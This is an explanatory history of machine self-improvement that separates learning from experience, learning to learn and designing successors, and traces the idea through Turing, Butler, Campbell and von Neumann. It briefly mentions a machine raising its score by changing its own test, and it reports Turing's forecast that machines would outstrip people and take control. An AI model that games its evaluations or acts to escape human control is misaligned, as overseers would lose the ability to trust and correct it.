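# How machine self-improvement shifted from learning from experience to machines designing machines

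## Three things that "self-improvement" can mean

Machine self-improvement is the idea that a machine can raise its own performance without a person redesigning it for each gain. The idea is nearly as old as the electronic computer. Between 1947 and 1970, researchers in Britain and the United States wrote about machines that would learn from experience, get better at learning, or design better machines, and they used the same few loose phrases for all three. Alan Turing, the British mathematician, planned a machine that people would teach like a child. The 1955 proposal for a workshop at Dartmouth College, which gave artificial intelligence its name, listed self-improvement among its topics. I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Turing during the war, argued in 1965 that a machine cleverer than any person would design a still cleverer one. People now use the term "recursive self-improvement"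 for a loop in which each improved system helps to make the next improvement.

A forecast of "self-improving machines" can therefore be right in one sense and wrong in another. Suppose somebody in 1955 had predicted such machines within ten years. If they meant machines that learn from experience, the prediction came true early, because by the late 1950s Arthur Samuel had a checkers program that learned by playing against itself (ACM, 2025). If they meant a machine that designs its own successor unaided, the prediction had still not come true in June 2026, when Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of the AI company Anthropic used that definition and added, "We are not there yet." *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, 2026) reprints their passage in a list that starts with Good, and notes that most of the terms in the list were never taken up by anyone else.

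Specialists use the term no more consistently. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, sorted 1,250 papers from 2024 to 2026 and found the same label applied both to a model that rereads its draft and fixes a mistake and to a program that rewrites its own code.

### Stored programs, neural networks and reinforcement

A program is a list of instructions. On ENIAC, an American computer of the mid-1940s, people set up the program with cables and switches, outside the memory that held the numbers. John von Neumann's 1945 design for the next machine, EDVAC, put instructions and numbers in the same memory. In 1947 John Mauchly, who had helped design ENIAC, pointed out that one set of instructions could therefore alter another, just as it could alter numbers, so a machine could change its own stored program.

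Haigh, Priestley and Rope, in *Reconsidering the Stored-Program Concept*, trace the phrase "stored program" to Nathaniel Rochester's team at IBM in 1949. Their account suggests that programs first altered themselves for modest purposes. Von Neumann's design let a program overwrite only the address in an instruction, the part that gives the place in memory to fetch from or jump to. A programmer would have used this to end a loop or to move along a table of figures. Later machines let a program overwrite any part of itself, but improvement also requires some way to tell a better program from a worse one.

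An artificial neural network stores a machine's ability in another form, as the strengths of connections between simple units loosely modelled on nerve cells. The strength of a connection determines how much one unit's value affects the next. Training strengthens some connections and weakens others until the network gives the right answers. *They used physics to find patterns in information* (Davour, 2024), a popular account of that year's Nobel Prize in Physics, compares ordinary software to a recipe and a network to a person who learns from examples. The physicist John Hopfield's 1982 network had 30 units and 435 connections; large language models can have more than a trillion adjustable numbers. Because the connection strengths, or weights, are numbers in memory, training changes the computer's data and usually leaves the program that makes those changes as somebody wrote it.

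Reinforcement is learning by reward and punishment, where a signal after some behaviour makes that behaviour more or less likely to recur. The word comes from psychology, but animal trainers have relied on the practice for thousands of years, as ACM points out. For a machine, the signal is a number. It carries less information than a correction, because a low score shows that something went wrong but not what would have been right.

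### One program, three kinds of improvement

A hypothetical example, with invented figures, helps distinguish the three meanings. A post office has a program that sorts letters into two trays, local and long-distance. The program looks for features of the address, such as a certain first digit in the postcode, and each feature has a weight. It adds up the weights of the features it finds and sends the letter to the local tray if the total is above zero. The weights start at random, so at first the program sorts 50 letters in 100 correctly, no better than chance.

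In *learning from experience*, a machine changes its behaviour based on results, using a learning rule that stays fixed. Suppose a letter has two features, with weights of 0.3 and −0.2. The total is 0.1, so the program sends the letter to the local tray, but it was meant for a distant town and comes back. After a mistake like this, the learning rule subtracts 0.1 from the weight of every feature present, and after the opposite mistake it adds 0.1. The weights become 0.2 and −0.3, the total becomes −0.1, and the same letter would now go the right way. After 10,000 letters the program sorts 90% correctly, but it improves no further because some addresses can't be sorted correctly by adding up weights. Learning also slows as the program improves, because the rule changes the weights only after an error and errors become less frequent.

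Good defined learning in a 1959 lecture, but the usual modern definition is Tom Mitchell's from 1997. Under it, a program learns from experience *E*, for a class of tasks *T* and a performance measure *P*, if its performance at *T*, as measured by *P*, improves with *E*. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) starts from this definition. The letter sorter meets it easily. The definition doesn't specify where the learning rule comes from, and in the sorter's case a programmer supplied it.

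*Learning to learn* means that a machine changes its own learning rule based on results; Good called it learning of type II. The sorting program now tries out other rules on copies of itself. One rule makes corrections of 0.5 at first and smaller ones as errors become rare. A copy with this rule reaches 90% after 2,000 letters, where the old rule needed 10,000, so the program adopts it. On the day of the switch, the program sorts exactly as well as it did the day before, so measuring only its accuracy with letters would miss most of the change. The benefit appears later, when the post office moves the program to parcels and it has to start from 50% again.

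Machines have done this in practice. Oh, Kemaev and colleagues (2025), at Google DeepMind, replaced the hand-written learning rule of reinforcement learning with a neural network. A large population of agents, programs that act in simulated environments, learned by this rule, and an outer process adjusted the rule according to how well they performed. The finished rule was then used to train new agents in environments that had not been used to develop it, and it did better than many rules designed by experts. However, people designed the outer process, and the discovered rule did not change it.

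*Designing a successor* means that a machine designs another machine, or a new version of itself, that performs better. Suppose the post office program has a routine for writing sorting programs. It writes several, tests each on 1,000 old letters whose destinations the staff know, and keeps the best. The winner has no weights. It looks up the whole postcode in a table, sorts 98% of letters correctly from the first morning, and learns nothing afterwards. This kind of improvement need not include the others. Gradient Flow's *Self-Improvement Without the Science Fiction* makes a similar point about present-day systems, which can do any one of continual learning, tested self-improvement and recursion without the rest.

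The old sorter still gets 90%. Whether anything has improved *itself* depends on whether the post office regards the new program as version two or as a replacement. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, asks what the "self" in the phrase refers to. Lermen, in *The Term Recursive Self-Improvement Is Often Used Incorrectly*, would reserve the term for a system that rewrites the algorithm it runs on. Lermen excludes AI that automates AI research because it works on models whose insides it does not understand, which may not include itself, and because it gets its results more slowly. In a forum discussion, *What do people mean by “recursive self-improvement”?*, one participant distinguished a model that trains the next model from scratch from a model that changes its own architecture and keeps all its memories and goals. Another replied that creating a new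 version of oneself sounded much like creating a successor. The reply is more useful for this history, because the early writers had no trained models whose memories might or might not survive, and their argument depended on a machine doing the designing.

### Four questions to ask of any scheme

The names alone will not settle what a given author had in mind, since authors used them freely. Four questions do better.

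1. What is changed?
2. Who makes the change?
3. Who judges the result?
4. Does the improved machine make the next improvement?

For the post office the answers run as follows.

| | Adjusting weights | Changing the rule | Writing a new sorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is changed | The weights | The rule for adjusting weights | The whole program |
| Who makes the change | A fixed rule, written by a programmer | A fixed procedure for comparing rules | The old program's design routine |
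| Who judges the result | Staff who return missorted letters | The same returns, counted for each rule | A test on 1,000 old letters that staff chose |
| Does the improved machine make the next improvement? | No: better weights do not improve the rule | No: a better rule does not improve the comparing | No: the new sorter cannot design |

Similar edits can change either what a system does or how it learns, depending on what the edited part is used for. Pu and colleagues give the example of a coding agent, a program that writes software. An instruction to run tests before handing in work is part of the agent's behaviour, while an instruction about which corrected examples to train on is part of how it learns, though both may be a line of English in the same file. Han, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI*, make the same distinction for a robot that learns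 to grasp. Practice on failed attempts updates the robot's skill, whereas a new procedure for choosing which attempts to collect changes the process that produces the skill.

*Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (Luo, Bai and colleagues, 2026) uses the word "improver" for whatever revises the learning procedure, which may be a person, a fixed rule, a search or something learned. Descriptions of self-improving machines most often overstate the machine's role in making these revisions. If engineers revise a robot's training every month and get better at it with practice, the robot improves, but the growing skill at improving it belongs to the engineers.

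"Better" sounds like a plain fact, so it is easy to overlook the judge who decides what it means. Chen and colleagues include the judge in their definition: a system improves itself when it takes part in producing a better version of itself or its outputs, where some evaluator defines "better". If the 1,000 old letters had all had typed addresses, a sorter that could not read handwriting might have scored 98% and then failed on handwritten letters at the counter. The risk of a misleading score grows if the machine is also allowed to change the test, since the score can then rise because the test has become easier.

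The last question is whether the improvement process itself improves or is merely repeated. Suppose the post office runs its design routine every January on the past year's letters and gets sorters that are 98%, then 98.5%, then 98.7% accurate. Each sorter is better than the one before, but the routine hasn't changed, so the gains come from the extra letters. Luo and colleagues insist that a fixed improver can keep producing better versions without any recursion. The process becomes recursive if the routine also writes a better design routine, which then writes the next one, because skill gained in one round is then used in the following round.

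Pu and colleagues put the structure into two equations, which in simplified form read:

new *h* = *A*(*B*, *h*, *E*)

new *B*, new *U* = *U*(*B*, new *h*, *F*)

Here *h* is the machine's behaviour, *B* the rules and choices that govern its learning, *A* the learning process under those rules, *E* new experience, *F* feedback on performance and on earlier attempts at improvement, and *U* the procedure that revises *B*. Learning from experience uses only the upper line. Learning to learn also changes *B* but can leave *U* unchanged, as when the post office kept its procedure for comparing rules. In the recursive case, *U* appears on both sides of the lower line, so the procedure helps make its own replacement.

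The loop can extend beyond one program. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes a loop made up of AI agents, people, automatic tests and computers, in which the gains of one cycle add to the capacity for the next. In another passage that Cunningham reprints, Clark distinguishes a "maximalist" version, where a system designs its successor on its own, from a "prosaic" one, where the productivity of the AI laboratories themselves begins to compound. The answer to the last question can therefore be yes even with people still in the loop, provided that the improved machine contributes to the next round.

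Improving a machine's ability to improve does not guarantee accelerating gains. An optimising compiler, a program that turns code into faster machine instructions, can process its own code. The resulting compiler runs faster but produces the same instructions as before, so another round gains nothing. An entry on the online forum LessWrong therefore overstates the gains when it says that ordinary self-improvement yields a linear succession of them, while a machine that improves its ability to improve gets exponentially more from each step. Growth depends on how much each gain adds to the next, which is the arithmetic behind Good's 1965 argument. Han and colleagues accordingly treat a change to the improving process and a benefit from that change as separate findings that each need their own evidence.

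Luo and colleagues propose a test strict enough to show such a benefit. Suppose the post office's second design routine writes sorters that reach 98.5%, and it revises itself into a third, whose sorters reach 99%. The third must beat the second, and it does. It must also beat a control, which is the routine the second produces when it revises itself from the same records but without what it learned from earlier repairs. If the control's sorters also reach 99%, the earlier learning contributed nothing to the later gain.

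## Turing's machine that is taught like a child, 1947 to 1951

Turing (1947) first presented the idea of teaching a computer to a public audience in his *Lecture to L.M.S. Feb. 20 1947*, given to the London Mathematical Society. The lecture was about the hardware of the Automatic Computing Engine (ACE), which he had designed for Britain's National Physical Laboratory and which had not yet been built. Near the end he discussed what such machines might become. Copeland (2004), in *The Essential Turing*, calls this the earliest known public lecture to mention computer intelligence, and prints it with the later texts in which Turing developed the idea: a report of 1948, a paper of 1950 and a radio talk of about 1951.

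### Instructions that change themselves

Turing divided the people who would work with the ACE into masters, who would write its instruction tables (its programs), and servants, who would feed it cards and repair it. He expected the machine to take over from both. Mechanical limbs and sense organs would replace the servants. The masters would be replaced gradually, because once a technique had become routine, someone could write a table that let the machine carry it out. He thought the masters might resist by wrapping their work in mystery and "well chosen gibberish". Since the masters' work was programming, Turing was already imagining a machine that would do some of its own programming, though a person would still write the table for each technique it took over.

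He then took up the complaint that a computer can only do what people tell it to do. He imagined a machine whose initial instruction tables could alter themselves when there was good reason. The instructions might eventually change beyond recognition, in ways nobody had foreseen, while the machine still produced the results its makers wanted, and far more efficiently. Turing compared such a machine to a pupil who has learnt much from a master and added much more by his own work, and he thought one would have to call it intelligent.

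Like Mauchly in the same year, Turing had seen that a program could alter itself, but he wanted "a machine that can learn from experience". He told his audience that self-altering instructions provided a mechanism for this but did not get them very far. He only hinted at how the machine would distinguish good changes from bad ones. It should have contact with people so that it could adapt to their standards, and in chess the opponent's moves would provide that contact. In the text that Copeland prints, he also warned against expecting a machine to build up many tables on its own. Even after long training, a mathematician adds little to knowledge, so he saw no reason to demand more of a computer.

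### Pleasure and pain, in pencil and ink

Turing spent the next academic year on leave in Cambridge. Sir Charles Darwin, director of the National Physical Laboratory, wrote in a letter that the leave was for Turing to find out whether a machine could learn by experience. Turing answered in the summer of 1948 with *Intelligent Machinery*, a report to the laboratory. Darwin thought it a schoolboy's essay, unfit to publish, and it did not appear in print until 1968. Copeland regards it as effectively the first manifesto of artificial intelligence.

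In the report, Turing called talk of a machine modifying itself "really a nonsensical form of phraseology", though a convenient one. A complete description of a machine specifies which state follows each state it can be in. This description already covers everything the machine will ever do, so it cannot change with time. A machine can be said to modify itself only if people carefully divide its operations into normal ones and self-modifying ones. For the ACE, Turing suggested an obvious division, in which the machine modifies itself whenever it alters the part of its store that holds instructions.

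Turing started with an "unorganised machine", a network of identical units joined at random. In the simplest kind, each unit holds a 0 or a 1 and takes inputs from two others. At every tick of a clock, it becomes 0 if both inputs were 1, and 1 otherwise. His example has five units, and so 32 possible states, and after three ticks it alternates between two of them. A more elaborate kind has a small circuit on each connection that can invert or block signals, and a trainer organises the network by setting these circuits. Turing suggested that an infant's cortex, the outer part of the brain, is an unorganised machine that upbringing organises.

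Copeland credits Turing as the first person known to have considered building computers from trainable networks of randomly arranged, neuron-like parts. Copeland also found an error in Turing's claim that a large enough network of the elaborate kind could do any job. The circuits as Turing defined them cannot perform some very simple logical operations. Using circuits that either pass a signal unchanged or block it fixes the error.

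A human child learns largely from rewards and punishments, so Turing tried to organise a machine with just two signals, pleasure and pain. The behaviour of this "P-type machine" follows a table with one row for each situation it can be in, and at the start some entries are blank. When the machine reaches a blank, it chooses between two alternatives at random and enters the choice tentatively. A pain signal cancels all the tentative entries, and a pleasure signal makes them permanent. Turing had no computer to run this on, so he worked it by hand, with tentative entries in pencil and permanent ones in ink.

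Turing's smallest example has five situations. In situation 3 the machine shows the letter B and goes to situation 1 or 2; in situation 1 it shows A and goes to 2 or 3. The early choices happened to send it from 3 to 1 and from 1 back to 3, so it kept alternating between B and A. A pain signal cancelled those choices, and the machine soon left the loop by going from 1 to 2. This is a very pure form of learning from experience, because only the entries change under the fixed rule about pencil and ink, and only the teacher judges.

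Turing got a larger P-type machine, with an added memory, to act as a universal machine, one that can run any program given enough storage. He first applied pain continuously and watched the machine's visible actions for thousands of ticks, until he could work out its hidden table from outside. He then designed the rest of the table himself, choosing a value for each blank entry and using pain and pleasure only to set it. He found this "perhaps a little disappointing", because nobody teaches a child that way.

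Turing had also hoped that old skills would become part of new ones, as when a machine that has learnt to add uses its addition routine to multiply. He could imagine how this might happen but could not do experiments on a large enough scale. He suggested that once computers were running, people could program both a pupil and a teaching policy, leave the two to run together, and check on them from time to time like an inspector of schools.

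Training of this kind produces what Turing called discipline. Intelligence also needs initiative, which he proposed to get through search. Many problems have the form "find a number *n* such that...", including the problem of finding a program for a given job, because every program can be given a number. Trying the numbers in order would be hopeless, since the right one would normally lie between 2 to the power 1,000 and 2 to the power 1,000,000. A better plan would be to give the machine a system of logic and let it search for a proof that yields the answer. Turing called this intellectual search and described two other kinds. Evolutionary search is the search for combinations of genes that survive. In cultural search, the human community looks for new techniques. Each person spends about twenty years absorbing what others have found, and may then add a very few discoveries.

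By 1948 Turing had described a machine that searches for programs. His example was a search for a program that calculates some function to a stated accuracy within a stated time. He did not apply the search to the search program itself.

### Sixty programmers or one child

The best-known version of the scheme appears in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (Turing, 1950), a paper for the philosophy journal *Mind*. Turing proposed replacing the question of whether machines can think with the imitation game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a computer, both out of sight, and has to say which is which. The computer tries to make the interrogator answer wrongly, while the person tries to help the interrogator answer correctly.

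Turing thought a machine would need no more than 10⁹ (a billion) binary digits of storage to play the imitation game well, at least against a blind opponent, because he believed the brain used most of its capacity for visual memories. The Manchester computer he was using held about 165,000 digits, one six-thousandth of that amount, but he considered 10⁷ practical already and expected engineers to supply the rest. He worried more about filling that storage with programs. He wrote about a thousand digits of program a day, and reckoned that sixty people working steadily for fifty years might finish the job, "if nothing went into the waste-paper basket".

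Sixty people each writing 1,000 digits a day would produce about 1.1 billion digits in fifty years if they worked every day, or 750 million if they worked 250 days a year. Turing's estimate for writing a billion digits is therefore right to the nearest power of ten, with no allowance for errors. It is also a worst case, because it assumes that hand-written program fills the entire store. Turing concluded that "some more expeditious method" was desirable.

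Turing found the method by asking how an adult mind develops from its initial state at birth, through education and other experience. He proposed programming a child's mind and educating it, instead of programming an adult's. He compared a child's brain to a new notebook, with little mechanism and many blank sheets, and hoped that there was so little mechanism that something like it would be easy to program. He assumed that educating it would take about as much work as educating a human child. The method still requires labour, but it replaces most of the programming in his estimate with teaching, which people already know how to do.

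The teaching begins with reinforcement, by signals of reward and punishment. Turing added that these terms assume no feelings in the machine.

Turing then explained why reinforcement could only be part of the process. If the teacher has no other way to communicate, the information that reaches the pupil cannot exceed the number of rewards and punishments. He imagined a child who has to discover by guessing the text of "Casabianca", a poem that British schoolchildren learnt by heart, and who is hit for every "no". A yes-or-no signal carries at most one binary digit, and identifying one letter out of 26 takes nearly five. If every letter were equally likely, a line of thirty letters would need about 140 signals. English is more predictable than that, so fewer would be needed, but the child would still be hit many times.

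For this reason the machine also needs "unemotional" channels, through which the teacher sends orders and facts in a symbolic language. The teacher first uses rewards and punishments to train the machine to obey orders in this language, and can then replace a great many punishments with one sentence.

Turing thought that opinions might differ on how much to build into the child machine at the start. It could be as simple as possible, or it could have a complete system of logic and a store of propositions marked as established facts, conjectures, theorems or statements by an authority. Some propositions would be commands, which the machine would carry out as soon as they counted as established. For example, if a teacher types an order to do some homework, the machine records as a fact that the teacher has said this. If it also has stored as a fact that everything the teacher says is true,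 it derives the command and starts the homework. Muggleton (2012), in *Alan Turing and the development of Artificial Intelligence*, treats the built-in logic as a separate route to machine intelligence, alongside direct programming and learning from scratch.

A system of logic permits many steps at any moment, and choosing well among them separates a brilliant reasoner from what Turing called a "footling" one. The machine would therefore need rules about which rules to apply, such as avoiding a method once it has proved another to be quicker. The teacher might supply these rules, or the machine might work them out by generalising from experience. In the second case the machine would be improving how it reasons, which comes close to learning to learn.

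Turing also recommended a random element. He saw learning as a search for behaviour that satisfies the teacher, and a searcher can either work through the possibilities in order or pick them at random. He illustrated this with the problem of finding a number between 50 and 200 that equals the square of the sum of its digits. The example is odd because only 81 fits. An orderly search starting from 51 reaches it on the thirty-first try, while random picks among the 149 candidates would need 149 tries on average. His argument for randomness depends on there being many solutions, but also long stretches without any, which can delay an orderly search. He thought satisfactory forms of behaviour were probably very numerous, and noted that evolution also searches at random.

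Turing still had to explain how learning could change a machine's rules if those rules already described everything it would do, whatever happened to it, a puzzle he had met in 1948. He replied that the rules which change are "of a rather less pretentious kind", with only a passing validity, and that permanent rules lie beneath them. He suggested a parallel with the Constitution of the United States. Ordinary laws change under it, as learnt habits would change under the child machine's fixed program. The parallel is imperfect, because the Constitution also lays down how it can be amended, and Turing gave his machine no rule for changing its permanent rules.

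### The experimenter in the place of natural selection

Turing wrote that nobody could expect to find a good child machine at the first attempt. An experimenter would have to build one, teach it, see how well it learned, then try another and see whether it was better or worse. Turing compared this process to evolution, with the machine's structure corresponding to hereditary material, changes to that structure to mutations, and the experimenter's judgment to natural selection.

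Turing expected the experimenter to be faster than nature, for two reasons. Survival of the fittest is a slow way to measure an advantage, and an intelligent observer should be able to see it sooner. The experimenter can also choose the mutations, and one who can trace the cause of a weakness can probably think of a change that will fix it.

Turing's scheme therefore has one process inside another. While a child machine is being taught, it changes its own behaviour by a fixed rule. The experimenter can change that rule from one machine to the next, and judges each change. Even a very well-taught machine helps improve the next design only because the experimenter can see what worked.

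In practice, the division of labour between teacher and machine was not always clear. In January 1952 the BBC broadcast a discussion between Turing, the mathematician Max Newman, the philosopher Richard Braithwaite and the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson. Turing said he had taught a machine some simple operation, and that it had needed a great deal of teaching because it learnt so slowly. Jefferson asked who had been learning, Turing or the machine. In the script Copeland prints, Turing answered that he supposed they both had.

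### The atomic pile

The 1950 paper also contains a comparison that superficially resembles an early theory of runaway improvement. Ada Lovelace had written in the 1840s that Charles Babbage's Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that he never completed, could only do what people knew how to order it to do. Turing restated her objection by comparing the machine to a piano string struck by a hammer. A person injects an idea into the machine, which responds for a while and then falls silent.

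He then compared minds to atomic piles, the name at the time for nuclear reactors. A neutron that enters a small pile causes a disturbance that dies away. In a pile above a certain critical size, the disturbance grows until it destroys the pile. Turing thought that most human minds are below critical size: an idea presented to them gives rise on average to less than one idea in reply. A few are above it, and may turn a single idea into a whole theory. He judged that animals' minds are definitely below it, and asked whether a machine could be made that is above it.

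In an invented example below the critical point, each idea prompts 0.8 further ideas on average, so one injected idea leads to 1 + 0.8 + 0.64 and so on, for a total of five ideas. If each idea prompts 1.1 on average, which is above the critical point, the tenth round contains between two and three ideas, the fiftieth contains about 117, and the total grows without limit.

In Turing's comparison, ideas multiply, but each idea prompts the same number of new ones throughout, so the mind gets no better at having them. His examples of minds above critical size were people, and developing a theory from a chance remark does not make a person able to develop theories ever faster. The comparison answers Lovelace's objection because it describes a machine that produces far more than anyone put in, but it does not describe an improved machine making further improvements. Turing left his question open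 and claimed little for the passage, which he classed among "recitations tending to produce belief".

### Machines that help to write their own programs

Turing had gone further a few pages earlier, in a brief reply to the claim that no machine could be the subject of its own thought. He argued that a machine solving an equation has, in a sense, that equation as its subject matter, and that a machine can be its own subject matter in the same sense. People could use it to help make up its own programs or to predict the effect of changes to its own structure. It could also observe the results of its behaviour and modify its programs to achieve some purpose more effectively. Turing called these "possibilities of the near future, rather than Utopian dreams".

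This is the closest Turing came to describing a machine that designs its successor. A machine that modifies its program after observing the results may be doing ordinary learning from experience, or learning to learn if the modified part governs the learning. Predicting the effect of an alteration goes further, because it lets the machine assess a design before anyone builds it, as a designer must. But Turing wrote that the machine would *help* with its programs, which leaves room for a person to do most of the work, and he gave no standard for judging the changes beyond "some purpose". He also did not ask what would happen if the altered machine were better at predicting the effects of alterations, so that each improvement could help produce the next.

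He did not use the idea elsewhere in the paper either. When he estimated how long it would take to write a billion digits of program, he assumed sixty human workers and no help from the machine. In his method for improving the child machine's structure, the experimenter predicts which changes will help.

### The schoolmaster's two keys

Turing returned to the child machine in *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (1951), a talk for *The '51 Society*, a BBC radio programme made in Manchester. This time he proposed a way for the learning to work inside the machine, and a safeguard against cheating. A machine's maker could easily arrange its lessons to build up a structure planned from the start, which Turing thought almost as bad as hiding a man inside. His own P-type experiment had come close to doing this. He therefore proposed that a skilled schoolmaster do the teaching without knowing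 in detail how the machine worked. A mechanic could keep the machine running and restore it to an earlier state after a fault, but could take no part in the lessons.

The machine's memory would be a chronological list of every statement made to it or by it and every move it had made in its games. The machine would also have "indexes of experiences". One might list words alphabetically with the times they had occurred, and another might list patterns of pieces on parts of a Go board. To choose what to do, the machine would look up the features of its present situation in the indexes, find what it had done in similar situations, and check whether the outcome had been good or bad.

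The same choice will often have led to different outcomes in the past. Suppose a machine playing Go finds a familiar pattern in one corner, and its index lists seven earlier games in which it attacked from that pattern, five with good outcomes and two with bad ones. A crude rule is to follow the majority, so the machine attacks. Turing expected crude rules to work tolerably well at first, since engineers often solve problems with rules of thumb based only on superficial features.

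The schoolmaster would have two keys, one for pleasure and one for pain, to mark outcomes as good or bad. In time the machine would learn to treat other conditions as desirable or undesirable because they had regularly accompanied the keys. It might find the schoolmaster's angry expressions so ominous that he no longer needed to "apply the cane". The machine would again have a random element, a tape of 0s and 1s that settled some of its choices. An experimenter could fake ten of the digits to push the machine's development in a good direction. Ten binary digits have 1,024 possible combinations, so about one machine in 1,024 would get the same advantage by luck.

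Unlike the 1948 machine, the machine with indexes could, at a later stage of its education, store important parts of its own configuration in memory, and so begin to remember what its thoughts had been. That would make new kinds of index possible, some of which the machine might introduce after noticing patterns in the old ones. At a very late stage it would probably have investigated the choice rule too, "by means of some kind of index", and might have replaced the counting of votes with something much more sophisticated. In the text as Copeland gives it, this is learning to learn, and the machine does it alone. The Go player would keep a record of which ways of weighing its past games had led to wins, as well as a record of the games themselves.

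In the 1952 discussion, Turing also said he hoped for "a sort of snowball effect", in which the more the machine had learnt, the more easily it would learn other things, because in learning any particular thing it would probably also be learning to learn more efficiently. He hoped it would then pick up some of what its teachers had planned to teach without being taught it. Turing had seen this happen in intelligent people, and thought that a machine that never did it must lack something. He had not yet seen it in his own experiments.

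### How the pupils overtake their teachers

Turing ended the radio talk with a forecast that assumed, for the sake of argument, that such machines were possible. Once machine thinking had started, he thought, "it would not take long to outstrip our feeble powers". The machines would not die, and they could sharpen their wits by conversing with one another, so people would have to expect them to take control at some stage, as in Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon*. Intellectuals who feared for their jobs would be mistaken, because they would have plenty to do trying to understand what the machines were saying.

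Both of Turing's reasons for thinking that machines would surpass their teachers concern learning. A machine that doesn't die keeps everything it has learnt, whereas each human generation spends its first twenty years catching up. Conversation would let each machine learn from what the others had found. In 1948 Turing had credited discoveries to the human community more than to individuals, and machines that talk among themselves would form a community of their own, with longer memories. His argument doesn't involve machines designing other machines or rebuilding themselves.

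The argument is also brief. Turing said that rapid overtaking "seems probable" but didn't estimate how quickly machines would learn. Long life and conversation explain why machines might go on improving after a person has stopped, but they don't show that the improvement would be fast, and his own machines had been very slow. The snowball effect would have strengthened the case, but he mentioned it only in the later discussion, as a hope.

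In another BBC talk, broadcast on 15 May 1951, Turing considered whether people could stay in charge. He said that even if people could keep the machines subservient, for instance by turning off the power at strategic moments, they would feel greatly humbled as a species. He compared the danger to the possibility that pigs or rats might supersede humanity, but thought the danger from machines was much closer.

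### What Turing predicted

The texts contain several predictions that readers often merge into one. Some are about what will happen by a stated time, some are about what will follow if something else happens first, and others have neither a date nor a condition.

Turing's most famous prediction is about the imitation game. He believed that in about fifty years people would be able to program computers to play it so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of making the right identification after five minutes of questioning. Guessing alone gives 50 per cent, so the interrogator would do at most 20 points better than chance. Copeland points out that some writers have reversed the figure, reporting that machines would fool the interrogator 70 per cent of the time. Turing predicted only that they would do so at least 30 per cent of the time.

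Turing made two other forecasts about tests of this kind. In the May 1951 broadcast he said that by the end of the century it would probably be "extremely difficult" to tell a machine's typed answers from a man's, and he mentioned no time limit for the test. In 1952 Newman asked him about a contest with no questions barred, and supposed that it would be a long time before a machine stood any chance. Turing agreed, and said it would take at least a hundred years. Copeland takes the 1952 forecast to be about a more substantial success than passing the five-minute game. The 1951 forecast is harder to reconcile with the 1952 one, because the two seem to describe much the same achievement but give different dates for it.

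Taken separately, the claims are these.

| Text | What Turing predicted | Date or condition |
|---|---|---|
| Lecture, 1947 | The computer takes over the work of the people who program it and of those who tend it | "As time goes on" |
| *Mind*, 1950 | Machines help to make up their own programs, predict the effect of alterations in their own structure, and modify their programs in the light of results | The near future |
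| *Mind*, 1950 | Computers with about 10⁹ digits of storage play the imitation game so well that an average interrogator has at most a 70 per cent chance of being right after five minutes | About fifty years, so around 2000 |
| *Mind*, 1950 | People can speak of machines thinking without expecting anyone to contradict them | The end of the century |
| *Mind*, 1950 | Machines compete with people in all purely intellectual fields | "Eventually", as a hope |
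| Broadcast, May 1951 | People can program a machine so that its typed answers are extremely hard to tell from a man's | Probably by the end of the century |
| Broadcast, May 1951 | Machines that think more intelligently than people come to threaten humanity's position | If it happens at all, almost certainly within a thousand years |
| Radio talk, about 1951 | Machines outstrip human powers | Not long after machine thinking has started |
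| Radio talk, about 1951 | Machines take control | "At some stage" after they have outstripped people |
| Discussion, 1952 | What a machine has learnt makes further learning easier, in a snowball effect | No date; a hope for machines that learn well |
| Discussion, 1952 | A machine stands a chance in the imitation game with no questions barred | At least a hundred years, so not before 2052 |

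## Early arguments that a machine could build a better machine

Turing's child machine improves through teaching, and a person chooses each new design. Other writers started from the fact that factories were full of machines that made machines, and asked whether a machine could ever build one better than itself. They took their ideas from evolution and later from logic, and had little to do with research on learning until the 1950s.

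### From breeding machines to machines that build

The English writer Samuel Butler read Darwin's *On the Origin of Species* while farming sheep in New Zealand, and in June 1863 he published a letter, "Darwin Among the Machines", in a Christchurch newspaper. He wrote that machines were developing far faster than animals or plants, and that "we are ourselves creating our own successors". *Babbage Meets Darwin*, a chapter in a history of self-reproducing machines, traces the idea from this letter to Butler's novel *Erewhon* (1872), which points out that nearly every machine in use had been made by other machines.

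In Butler's account, however, people did the designing. They spent labour, time and thought on making machines "breed better and better" because they believed it was in their interest. His machines evolve much like farm cattle, with a breeder deciding which animals to keep. He also imagined that machines would one day have their own reproductive organs, of a kind people could hardly yet conceive, but he did not describe how these would work.

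In *The Last Evolution*, a story for the magazine *Amazing Stories*, the American writer John W. Campbell (1932) described machines that design their own successors. While invaders from another star are killing all life on Earth, the thinking machines spend a day building a new machine, F-1, in which they pool their memories. F-1 wrecks its own generators building F-2, which advises against repairing them: "It is not worth it, my type is better." F-2 then makes two beings of pure force. The first attacks F-2 and is destroyed by it, and the second drives the invaders away.

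A human scientist, Roal, still supplies the ideas. He guesses how to release a new form of energy and later suggests a machine made of force, and each time a machine works out the details. He also explains that machines improve so fast because they can change themselves overnight, while people need thousands of years. F-1 makes F-2 and F-2 makes something better, so the improved machine makes the next improvement. But Campbell was writing fiction and did not have to explain how F-1 determined what to build. Good remarked in 1965 that people seldom made this kind of point outside science fiction.

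### Von Neumann's constructor

Von Neumann approached the question through logic in *The General and Logical Theory of Automata*, a lecture he gave in Pasadena in September 1948. Living things produce offspring as complicated as themselves, and over long periods evolution has produced more complicated organisms from simpler ones. This conflicts with what seems to follow from how one machine would build another. The builder must contain a complete description of the other machine, as well as the equipment to carry the description out, so it seems that it must always be more complicated than anything it makes.

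Von Neumann tried to resolve the conflict by designing a self-reproducing machine on paper. *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata*, a posthumous book that includes his December 1949 lectures at the University of Illinois, gives a fuller version of the design. The machine floats among an unlimited supply of simple parts of about a dozen kinds, including girders, muscles that contract, parts that weld or cut, and parts that pass on or block signals. It catches the parts that drift against it and tests them to identify them. A girder, for example, doesn't carry a signal.

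The design has three working units and a tape, which is a chain of girders whose side pieces stand for 0s and 1s.

- Unit A, the universal constructor, builds any machine whose description is on the tape.
- Unit B, the copier, makes a second tape identical to the first.
- Unit C, the control, starts A and B in turn and releases the finished product.

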